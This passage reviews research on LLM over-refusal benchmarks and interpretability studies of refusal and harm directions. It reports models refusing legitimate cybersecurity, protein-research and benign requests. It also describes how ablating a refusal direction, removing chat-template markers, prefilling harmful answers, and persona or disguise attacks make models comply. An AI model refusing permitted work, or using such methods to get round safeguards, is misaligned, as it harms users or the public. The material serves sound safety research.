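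Every safe question in XSTest contains words that are common in dangerous requests. Some of the words have a second meaning or belong to a figure of speech, such as "killing time". Others are harmless because of the target or the setting, as in a question about building a weapon in Minecraft. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made by slightly editing the safe questions. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

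The researchers tested three models from 2023, two of them both with and without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation). They read every response themselves, and the table shows how often each model refused completely.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 points |
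| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 points |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 points |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 partly refused another 21.6% of the safe questions. When a question contained a figure of speech, the model often refused the literal meaning and then answered what the user had meant.

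Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to lexical overfitting, meaning the models are too sensitive to particular words. They suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests during Llama 2's safety training. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

Individual words can't fully explain these refusals, because the unsafe versions of the requests contain most of the same words, and even the most over-cautious setup refused the unsafe versions far more often. Llama 2 also refused some requests that it had apparently interpreted correctly. With its system prompt, it refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting, although it mostly identified the setting. Asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to harm people "in a video game or in real life". This refusal looks more like the result of an overly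 broad rule about violence than of a misread word.

### Separating harm from vocabulary

XSTest has no harmless questions without alarming words, so it can't be used to measure how much those words add to refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) includes a group of these questions in a preregistered experiment, meaning that Kwon fixed the design before seeing the results. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public set, and Kwon sorted them by whether they contained words from a fixed list. The harmless requests with alarming words came from XSTest, and those without came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Each of the four groups had 120 requests, and the table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused them.

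| Request | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Alarming words raised refusal by 51 points when the request was harmless and made no difference when it was harmful. Harm was enough by itself to cause refusal, and alarming words were often enough without it. A model that refuses only when harm and a familiar form occur together would show the opposite pattern. These results would fit a model that refuses when the combined evidence from both passes a threshold, which also fits Klerings and colleagues' results for grammar.

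Kwon summarized the results with a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β<sub>0</sub> + 5.12 × harm + 2.20 × alarming words

P is the probability of refusal, and each factor is 1 if present and 0 if not. Harm therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by e<sup>5.12</sup>, or about 167, and alarming words multiply them by e<sup>2.20</sup>, or about 9.

The figure of 167 is imprecise, and the ranking of the two factors is more reliable than the estimated size of either. The model refused every harmful request, so an ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimate for harm. Kwon's fitting method presumably pulled both coefficients toward zero. That would also explain why the estimate for alarming words is 9, when the two harmless groups alone give an odds ratio of about 16.

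Alarming words can't raise the refusal rate of a model that already refuses every harmful request, so Kwon repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests with them. The odds ratios were about 17 for harm and 1.7 for alarming words. Kwon describes the 7-point difference between the harmful groups as a small but real effect of vocabulary. But with 120 requests per group, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

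The study has one author and covers two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The harmless groups also come from different datasets. XSTest consists of questions and Alpaca of instructions, so differences other than vocabulary may explain some of the 51-point gap, which Kwon treats as an upper bound on the effect of vocabulary. The harmful groups both come from AdvBench, which avoids this problem, but if AdvBench requests have a recognizable style, a model that responds to the style would refuse both groups equally. Grammatical rewrites of harmful requests lower refusal in many models, so the 100% rates don't show that form is irrelevant.

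An earlier version of Kwon's analysis used only XSTest and seemed to show that refusal depends on an internal feature separate from harm. Kwon withdrew that conclusion after the new experiment. In XSTest, harm and refusal diverge mainly when a model refuses a harmless question that contains alarming words, so a study based on XSTest alone will overstate how independent harm and refusal are.

### Requests from cybersecurity defenders

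In some kinds of work, alarming words are unavoidable. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 requests for legitimate defensive work from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Among three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

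The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests that contained none. Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused none about analyzing logs, a task that needs little attack vocabulary.

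The paper describes the requests with and without attack words as semantically equivalent, but they are not rewrites of each other, and those with attack words may have asked for riskier help. The researchers also counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. In a check of 200 responses, this method labeled 50% as refusals, while human readers labeled 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but the ratio of 2.72 is also too high if false alarms are more common in answers about exploits and payloads.

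The published rates also imply that only about 5% of the requests contained a listed word and that these requests made up roughly one in eight refusals, so most refusals need another explanation. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals much better from an embedding, a numerical summary of the whole request, than from the attack words and statements of authorization. The embedding ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the words and statements and 50% for guessing. They conclude that models respond to semantic similarity to harmful content. However, an embedding also reflects style and the rest of the vocabulary, so this result rules out a short list of keywords as the explanation but not surface form in general.

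The models refused 21.8% of requests in which users claimed authorization, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may come from resubmitting the requests, since Larsen found that many requests get different responses on different runs. The highest refusal rate in the study was 50%, for requests with both attack words and a claim of authorization, but it appears to be based on only about ten requests.

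In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describing an attack that was already under way seemed to reduce refusals a little. The benefit disappeared when the request also contained attack words or a claim of authorization.

### Biology requests and separate filters

The cybersecurity requests differed in both task and wording. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 47 sets of three requests about protein research, and each set kept the task the same but changed the protein. The benign version concerned a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

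Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models, and the last column is the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 points |
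| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished between the levels of risk. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and distinguished them best. A small difference in refusal rates between the levels is not always a failure, because the dual-use requests still describe ordinary research, and a model could reasonably answer them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-calibrated model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these and Llama 3.3 70B only 1.3%. Gemini apparently applies a more permissive standard to research, while Llama hardly refuses anything in this field.

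Refusal rates depended on the task even when the protein was harmless. Anthropic's four Claude models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. A simple filter for the names of dangerous organisms would not produce this difference, although a filter for words used in design tasks might.

But these refusals may have come from a separate classifier rather than from the models. A deployed system can use one to read the request or the response and block it. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* explains that for Claude 4 and later models, the API reports a "refusal" when such classifiers intervene. In its guidance on Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters, Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests and suggests retrying with the older Sonnet 4.

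In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the Claude refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a policy filter issued standard refusals with little case-by-case reasoning. However, they automatically gave this code to any response that came back marked as filtered, without showing it to the judge models. The codes are therefore uniform partly because of how the data was recorded.

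The filter marker is better evidence. It appeared on every Claude refusal of the 15 requests that models should refuse, and on the great majority of Claude refusals in a follow-up test with four other system-prompt settings, one of which was no system prompt. Changing the system prompt moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 points in the two Claude models tested but by 86.7 points in Amazon Nova Pro, which refused nothing unless the prompt told it to refuse when in doubt. A filter that ignores the system prompt would explain Claude's stability, though Claude's refusal rates were already so high that they had little room to rise.

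Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign requests rose from 42% to 62% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. This resembles the effect of authorization on the cybersecurity requests, but the result comes from only 12 requests, each tried five times.

If a filter blocks a share f of requests and the model refuses a share m of the rest, the refusal rate that users see is:

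R = f + (1 − f)m

Opus 4.7's 76.6% refusal rate for benign requests could come from the filter, the model, or both. For example, the filter could have blocked 70% of the requests and the model refused 22% of the rest. If the filter blocked every request, as it may have done for dual-use requests, the rate would be 100% regardless of how the model would have responded. The increase between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could likewise come from a stricter filter, a change in the model, or both.

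The filter may itself depend on surface form, which matters just as much to users. But the model's training and activations don't explain the filter's errors. Researchers can avoid attributing these errors to the model by recording filter interventions separately or by running open models themselves, as Kwon did.

### Requests to break unjust rules

A model might also refuse because it puts a request into too broad a category. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them there was a good reason to break the rule, such as that it was discriminatory or that the authority behind it had no jurisdiction. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. All these requests involve breaking rules, so they aren't harmless in the same sense as a question about a Python process. The researchers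 therefore used automated checks to select cases in which a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice.

Across 18 model configurations from seven families, models refused 75.4% of requests for help breaking a rule when there was a good reason to break it. Refusals included responses that offered sympathy or legal options but not the help the user wanted. The models helped with 24.6% of these requests, compared with 4.2% of the control requests. Good reasons therefore made the models more likely to help, but the effect was small compared with their overall tendency to refuse.

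Some requests required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, which would be a separate reason to refuse. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the cases for this reason. In the other cases, the models still refused 59.6% of requests to get around unjust rules, but the gap in refusal rates between these requests and the control cases widened to 33.3 percentage points. Meaning therefore had more influence when there was no other obvious reason to refuse.

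When a rule didn't deserve to be followed, the models discussed whether it did in 57.5% of cases, compared with 4.5% of control cases. They also did so in more than half of their refusals. The judge model found such discussion more often than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason about a rule's legitimacy is decoupled from the decision to refuse. But a model can discuss an objection to a rule and reasonably decide that something else outweighs it, such as the legal risk to the user.

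"Helping someone break a rule" describes what a request means, so a model that refuses everything fitting that description is responding to meaning, though only to part of it. These results therefore don't suggest that refusal depends on form. Refusing less often doesn't imply better judgment. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to get around unjust rules, the highest rate in the study, but it also helped with 33.5% of the control requests.

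### Explaining a harmless purpose

Many requests are ambiguous until the user says what they are for. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more helpful after the user explains the purpose. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that sound harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and then mentions taking a marketing course. A language model wrote the user's later messages, following a planned sequence of moves such as explaining the purpose or complaining about the refusal.

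For each purpose, the researchers compiled a checklist averaging 18 items of harmless information that would help the user. For four of the 14 models, the table shows the percentage of these items that each provided. The last column shows how the share of conversations containing a harmful response changed between the first answer and the end of a conversation with clarification.

| Model | First answer | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation with clarification | Conversation without it | Conversations with harmful content |
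|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Stating the purpose at the start roughly doubled each model's score in the table. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had the information but misread the user's intent. That is probably part of the explanation, but the checklist covers what the user wanted and did not say, so even a full answer to the literal question might leave out the material the user needed for a marketing course.

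Of the 14 models, 13 provided more of the items in a conversation with clarification than when the user stated the purpose at the start. This comparison favors the conversations, because an item counted if it appeared in any of several responses. Conversations without clarification are a better comparison. In those, the models provided 15% to 50% of the items, compared with 37% to 75% with clarification. Responses scored 16.4 points above the model's average when the user explained the purpose, and 7.1 points below it when the user only complained or reworded the request. So the models responded to new information about the purpose and not merely to persistence.

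Clarification made models less safe, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The share of conversations with harmful content rose by 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce something harmful, and harm scores rose even without clarification, though by less. Explaining the purpose increased harm less than half as much as repeating the request with the purpose included.

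Claims of authorization, by contrast, increase refusal. One possible reason for the difference is that a stated purpose changes what a good answer would contain. For example, a model can tell a marketing student about brand accounts without explaining how to deceive anyone. A claim of authorization doesn't change the help requested, so the model has to either believe the claim or disregard it.

### When caution is reasonable

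A model can't check whether a user is really a marketing student. Refusing some harmless requests may therefore be the right policy, even for a model that understands them perfectly. Let p be the probability that a request has a harmful purpose, H the harm from helping in that case, and B the benefit of helping otherwise. Refusing is better on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or:

p > B / (B + H)

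If H is 99 times B, the model should refuse whenever p is above 1%. Suppose that 0.2% of plainly worded requests on some topic have a harmful purpose, but 3% of those containing a certain word do. The best policy is then to answer the first group and refuse the second, although 97% of the refused requests are harmless. Refusal would depend on the word only because the word is evidence about the purpose. A high rate of over-refusal on ambiguous requests therefore does not by itself show that a model ignores meaning.

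The same reasoning could justify suspicion of people who claim to have permission. By Bayes' rule, the claim multiplies the odds of a harmful purpose by:

P(claim | harmful purpose) / P(claim | harmless purpose)

If attackers make such claims more often than defenders do, the ratio is above 1 and the claim should make a model more cautious. Campbell and colleagues could not estimate this ratio because all their requests came from defenders.

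Röttger and colleagues make a practical version of this argument. They consider some over-refusal tolerable if it makes a model much safer, since refusing a harmless request usually does no direct harm. For instance, a developer might have a model refuse violent requests set in fiction so that users can't get real instructions by calling them part of a novel. Campbell and colleagues object that attackers can use models without safety training, while refusals hinder defenders. In the formula, H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, H is small, and the model should refuse only when a harmful purpose is fairly likely.

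The argument applies only to requests whose purpose is in doubt. Explaining how to stop a Python process is safe whoever the user is, and uncertainty about the user doesn't explain why Kimi K2.6 refused benign protein research almost as often as dual-use research. Protecting against harmful requests also doesn't require refusing so many harmless ones. In the XSTest experiment, GPT-4 completely refused 97.5% of the unsafe questions and none of the 25 questions with a safe setting, such as a sport or a video game.

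## Measurements of harm recognition and refusal inside the model

A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. To tell which happened, researchers measure and change the model's activations, and most start from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024.

### The refusal direction

A model's activations at one token and one layer can be treated as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the activations in each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

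r = μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>

For a new request with activations x, the refusal signal is the projection of x onto that direction:

(x · r) / |r|

The researchers calculated a separate direction r for every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They tested this method in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful requests. When the researchers removed the component along r at every layer and token, the models mostly stopped refusing. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

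Adding r may have produced the yoga answer by making the model represent yoga as harmful, or by pushing the model toward refusing, after which it gave a reason to match. The method can't distinguish these explanations, because the models refused most of the harmful requests used to compute r and answered most of the harmless ones. The harmful requests also came from safety test sets such as AdvBench, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, so r could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, the style of the collections, or a mixture of all three.

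Later work has also revised the idea that one direction is enough. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, cite studies that found several directions involved in refusal, including some related to role-play and hypothetical framing. The 2024 results already contained a hint of this. With r removed from its weights, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests, but to only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, so some of its refusals evidently don't need r.

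### Harm and refusal at different tokens

To separate harm from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of mistake in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

The researchers first recorded the model's activations for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. Then they took the requests it got wrong, either by answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one, and checked which of the two groups each one's activations were closer to. They did this at two positions: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the reply.

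| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model then refused, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether it refused.

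The second column of results is less surprising than the first. A model computes the first word of its reply from its activations at the last template token, so under almost any theory of refusal those activations would differ between "I'm sorry" and "Sure". The finding at the end of the request is more informative because harmless requests that a model refuses tend to sound alarming, yet their activations there were closer to those of ordinary harmless requests.

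The researchers defined a harm direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but with activations from the end of the request. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the similarity varied by layer. It was highest around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. The harm direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

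### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a model that recognizes harm should answer with a word of agreement. They described a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

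| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harm direction | Adding it gives "Certainly" | Subtracting it gives "No" |
| Adding the refusal direction | "No" | "No" |

Adding the harm direction makes the model refuse when the user simply asks for something, and makes it say "Certainly" when the user asks whether something is harmful. A direction that represents something closer to a judgment of harm could produce both effects, but one that merely promoted refusal phrases could not.

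The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it triggers refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm, because the answer stays "No" on harmless requests. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence, and on harmful requests the answer changes to the false statement that the request could not cause harm. If the answers reveal the model's judgment, the refusal direction made that judgment worse. A simpler explanation is that the direction promotes negative words, including "No".

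A user named jamies raised a related objection in a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The paper used "refusal" to mean stock phrases such as "Sorry" in one experiment and the answer "No" in the other. Jamies argued that "No" is an answer to the question, so if steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it has failed to produce a refusal, which may undermine the claim that the direction controls refusing at all.

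The authors replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. They said it may be shallower than a true decision to decline, because it directly elicits words that mean refusal in a given context. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering sometimes makes the model ignore the question and decline, and sometimes the model still says something like "No". They agreed that it is unclear whether models represent declining as a concept or only learn to produce the words. The exchange does not affect the evidence for a separate harm direction, but it weakens any argument that treats the refusal signal as a measure of what the model has decided.

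If the harm signal is separate from refusal, it should survive some of the changes that stop a model from refusing. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the grouping at the end of the request and tested it on persuasively reworded harmful requests that the model had answered. In Qwen2, the detector caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports a similar split among attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Attacks suppressed some heads in early layers, while others in the middle layers continued to respond to harm even when the attack succeeded.

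### What the chat template contributes

When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers that close the user's turn, models often stopped refusing harmful requests that they had refused before. The wording of the requests was the same, and the only thing missing was the part of the context where the model normally goes from reading to replying. This result led the researchers to look at the end of the template.

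Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call this dependence template-anchored safety. They compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. For each attention head, they measured how much of the last token's attention went to the request and how much went to the closing part of the template. With harmful requests, attention tended to move from the request to the template.

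Attention weights don't show what affects a model's choices, so the researchers also replaced activations. They ran a harmful request, swapped in activations from a harmless one in a single region, and measured the effect on the probability of compliance:

effect = P(comply | harmful request, region replaced) − P(comply | harmful request)

The effect was larger when they replaced activations from the template than when they replaced activations from the request itself.

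Leong and colleagues call the reliance on the template a shortcut, and it may be one. But the experiment shows where the model stores the information behind its decision, and that information could still be about meaning. Even a model that recognized harm perfectly might store its conclusion in the last tokens before the reply. The reliance would be a shortcut if the model refused only when those markers were present, which the experiment with missing markers tests.

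The template also affects refusal in the middle of an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) studied how models continue a harmful answer that somebody else began. After 25 tokens of such an answer, refusal fell from about 100% to below 10% in several models. They then inserted the assistant header, the part of the template that opens the assistant's turn, at intervals during the answer. Without the inserted header, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

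The header carries no information about harm. It makes the model refuse because the preceding text is harmful and because refusals came right after a header in training, so refusal here clearly needs both meaning and form. Asking the model directly whether its answer so far is harmful also worked. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2 9B refused on its own at most 1.3% of the time on four test sets, but a method that asks this question stopped 95% to 99% of the answers. The model could recognize the harm but did not act on it until something in the context prompted it to.

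Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations at the inserted header. These probes separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy, and probes on the last word of the answer did consistently worse. The token that names the assistant's role often gave the best results, and an inserted line break was much less useful.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied models that became less safe when trained to imitate other models. It removed more and more of the template and found that the format could considerably change how much safety the models lost, but no single component fully explained it. The effect of removing the role labels differed between models.

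### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

All of this work assumes that researchers can tell when activations represent harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On new requests from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95% on the same task. High accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

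The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while preserving the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy fell from 99–100% to 8–37%, depending on the model and the datasets, which means they still classified 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer had the structure of the originals. The table shows the results for requests based on AdvBench.

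| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless version flagged, same structure | Harmless version flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions, so they had picked up alarming words as well as sentence structure.

Probes can also fail badly on a new dataset. Wang and colleagues trained some probes on Alpaca and a set called ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on AdvBench. The probe for Llama-3.1-70B recognized 0.4% of the harmful requests, which is far worse than guessing, so it must have learned a pattern that led it to label harmful requests as harmless. The pattern was likely grammatical. Alpaca consists largely of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe could learn to treat questions as harmful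 and instructions as harmless. Such a probe would then miss the harmful requests in AdvBench because they are written as instructions.

More varied training data leads to much better results. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity, used 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary chat, and always tested a probe on a dataset left out of its training. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The Llama-3.1-8B probe still had an AUC of around 80% on the test sets where it was weak, and the Qwen3.5-9B probe typically had an AUC of about 95%. AUC is a more lenient measure than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of threshold, which is often wrong for a new dataset.

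David and Fomin found that a probe works better, by up to about 4 points on average, if the model receives a short instruction to classify the user's message. The instruction didn't have to mention malice. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking for a label of "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points, asking for a meaningless "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6, and irrelevant text of similar length made no difference. Using the real class names instead of "A" and "B" helped only at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

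The two researchers compare this with Min and colleagues' finding about random labels, because in both cases the format of the task mattered more than the content of the labels. They say they are not claiming that their probes detect harmfulness. Their result shows that a probe can work on unfamiliar data. A probe for harm should do this, but so might a probe for some feature common to many attacks.

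### Grammar and content on one direction

An informal analysis on an internet forum made the stronger claim that a direction related to refusal mostly reflects grammar. The author took 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", extracted the main direction of difference between the paired phrases in each of nine models, and measured where 80 short texts fell along it. The texts came in sets of four, one for each combination of harmful or neutral content with an instruction or a statement. For example, an instruction to write a tutorial about making a candle was paired with a description of candles as wax objects.

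Whether a text was an instruction or a statement accounted for much more of the variation than whether its content was harmful. The author measured this with partial η², which compares the variation due to one factor with that variation plus the unexplained remainder:

partial η² = SS<sub>factor</sub> / (SS<sub>factor</sub> + SS<sub>error</sub>)

The average sum of squared differences (SS) was 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for content, almost eight times as large for grammar. Harmful content tended to move texts in the unexpected direction, and "candle" scored higher than "bomb".

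"Eight times" is the ratio of these two statistics and doesn't mean that grammar moves a text eight times as far. Both factors have the same error term, so the averages can be converted into distances. The ratio of those distances is √[(0.638/0.362) / (0.083/0.917)], or about 4.4. The difference is still large, but its size depends heavily on the scale used.

A bigger problem is that the direction differs from the one Arditi and colleagues found. The author computed it from stock phrases rather than requests, averaged over all tokens, and didn't show that adding or removing it changes refusal. The smallest of the nine models, DistilGPT-2, has 82 million parameters and wasn't trained to refuse anything. The grammatical change also altered the meaning, because a statement about candles isn't a request. A model that responds differently to a request and a statement of fact isn't necessarily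 making an error.

Anticipating one objection, the author extracted a new direction from pairs of harmful and neutral instructions with the same grammar. Grammar still dominated, with 0.613 against 0.006 for content. But the method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the pair differences vary most, and it normally subtracts their average first. That average is what all the harmful texts would have in common, so the method itself may explain the failure to find a harm direction. The sample is also small, at 20 sets of texts, and the forum's moderators rejected the post. The analysis is best treated as a reason to test the standard refusal direction with the same design. It is consistent with Klerings and colleagues' finding that strengthening an "imperative" feature causes refusals, which is better evidence that grammar contributes to the refusal signal.

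### What a probe reads and what a model uses

Zhao and colleagues seem to show that models represent harm, while Wang and colleagues seem to show that the evidence for such representations is an illusion. The findings are compatible because what a probe detects, what the model represents and what drives its behavior can all differ.

A simple calculation shows how a probe can fail although the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose that harm shifts the activations by a vector u, that a suspicious form shifts them by a vector v, and that the two are at right angles. If every harmful request in the training data also has the suspicious form, the difference between the averages is u + v. Projected onto this direction (without dividing by its length), the three relevant kinds of request get these scores:

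- harmless, ordinary form: 0
- harmful, suspicious form: |u|² + |v|²
- harmless, suspicious form: |v|²

With a threshold halfway between the first two scores, the probe classifies the last kind as harmful whenever |v| is greater than |u|. So if form has even a slightly larger effect than harm, the probe will flag the question about bread every time. The model still has the information about harm along u, and could be using it alone to decide whether to refuse. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests of the same form would find u.

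Klerings and colleagues came close to that design by training a probe only on commands about related topics. Its accuracy was around 70%, far below the 98% that probes reach on mismatched datasets. The models and methods differ, but these results suggest that much of the near-perfect separation in the literature comes from differences in style and topic, and that some separation remains when those differences are small.

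The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' grouping at the end of the request. If the harmful requests came from collections with their own style, that style could explain why a harmful request that the model answered was close to the others. The model's answers to the question about harm are better evidence, because steering along the harm direction changed them in a way that fits the question's meaning. It is not obvious why a direction that contained only AdvBench's style would have that effect, though the harm direction could still contain some style as well.

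A model can also represent harm without acting on it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a model given unfinished harmful answers recognized the harm when asked but otherwise continued the answers. Conversely, a model may rely on information that a given probe misses. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged most harmless requests with the structure of harmful ones, but chat models don't usually refuse to explain how to make bread. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, seldom refused plainly worded harmless requests in Kwon's experiment.

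Steering comes closest to showing what drives behavior. It shows that the model responds when researchers push its activations along a direction, sometimes further than any ordinary request would, but not how much of an ordinary refusal comes from that direction. To find out, researchers would have to take pairs of requests that differ only in harm, or only in form, and swap the two requests' activations along that direction, without amplifying them. The share of the difference in refusal that moves with the swapped activations would measure how much the model normally relies on that direction.

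### Training the two signals to move together

Models may sometimes recognize harm without refusing. In July 2026, Chua and colleagues published HARC, a fine-tuning method meant to connect recognition and refusal more firmly. They first measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during successful attacks, and found that the pattern of signals differed by type of attack.

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal in the request |
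|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the results for the persona attack fit the description of a model that recognizes harm but does not refuse. The result for reworded requests is hard to reconcile with the original account of the refusal direction, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

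For the persona and rewording attacks, the harm signal was strong while the model wrote its answer, even if it had been missing in the request. The signal was weaker for requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes what it is producing. But the answer is itself harmful text, often in plainer words than the disguised request, so harm is easier to recognize there than in the request.

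HARC trains the model to have both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. Let p<sub>harm</sub> be the cosine between the harm direction and the activations at the end of the request, and p<sub>ref</sub> the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations at the template. For a target level m, the losses are:

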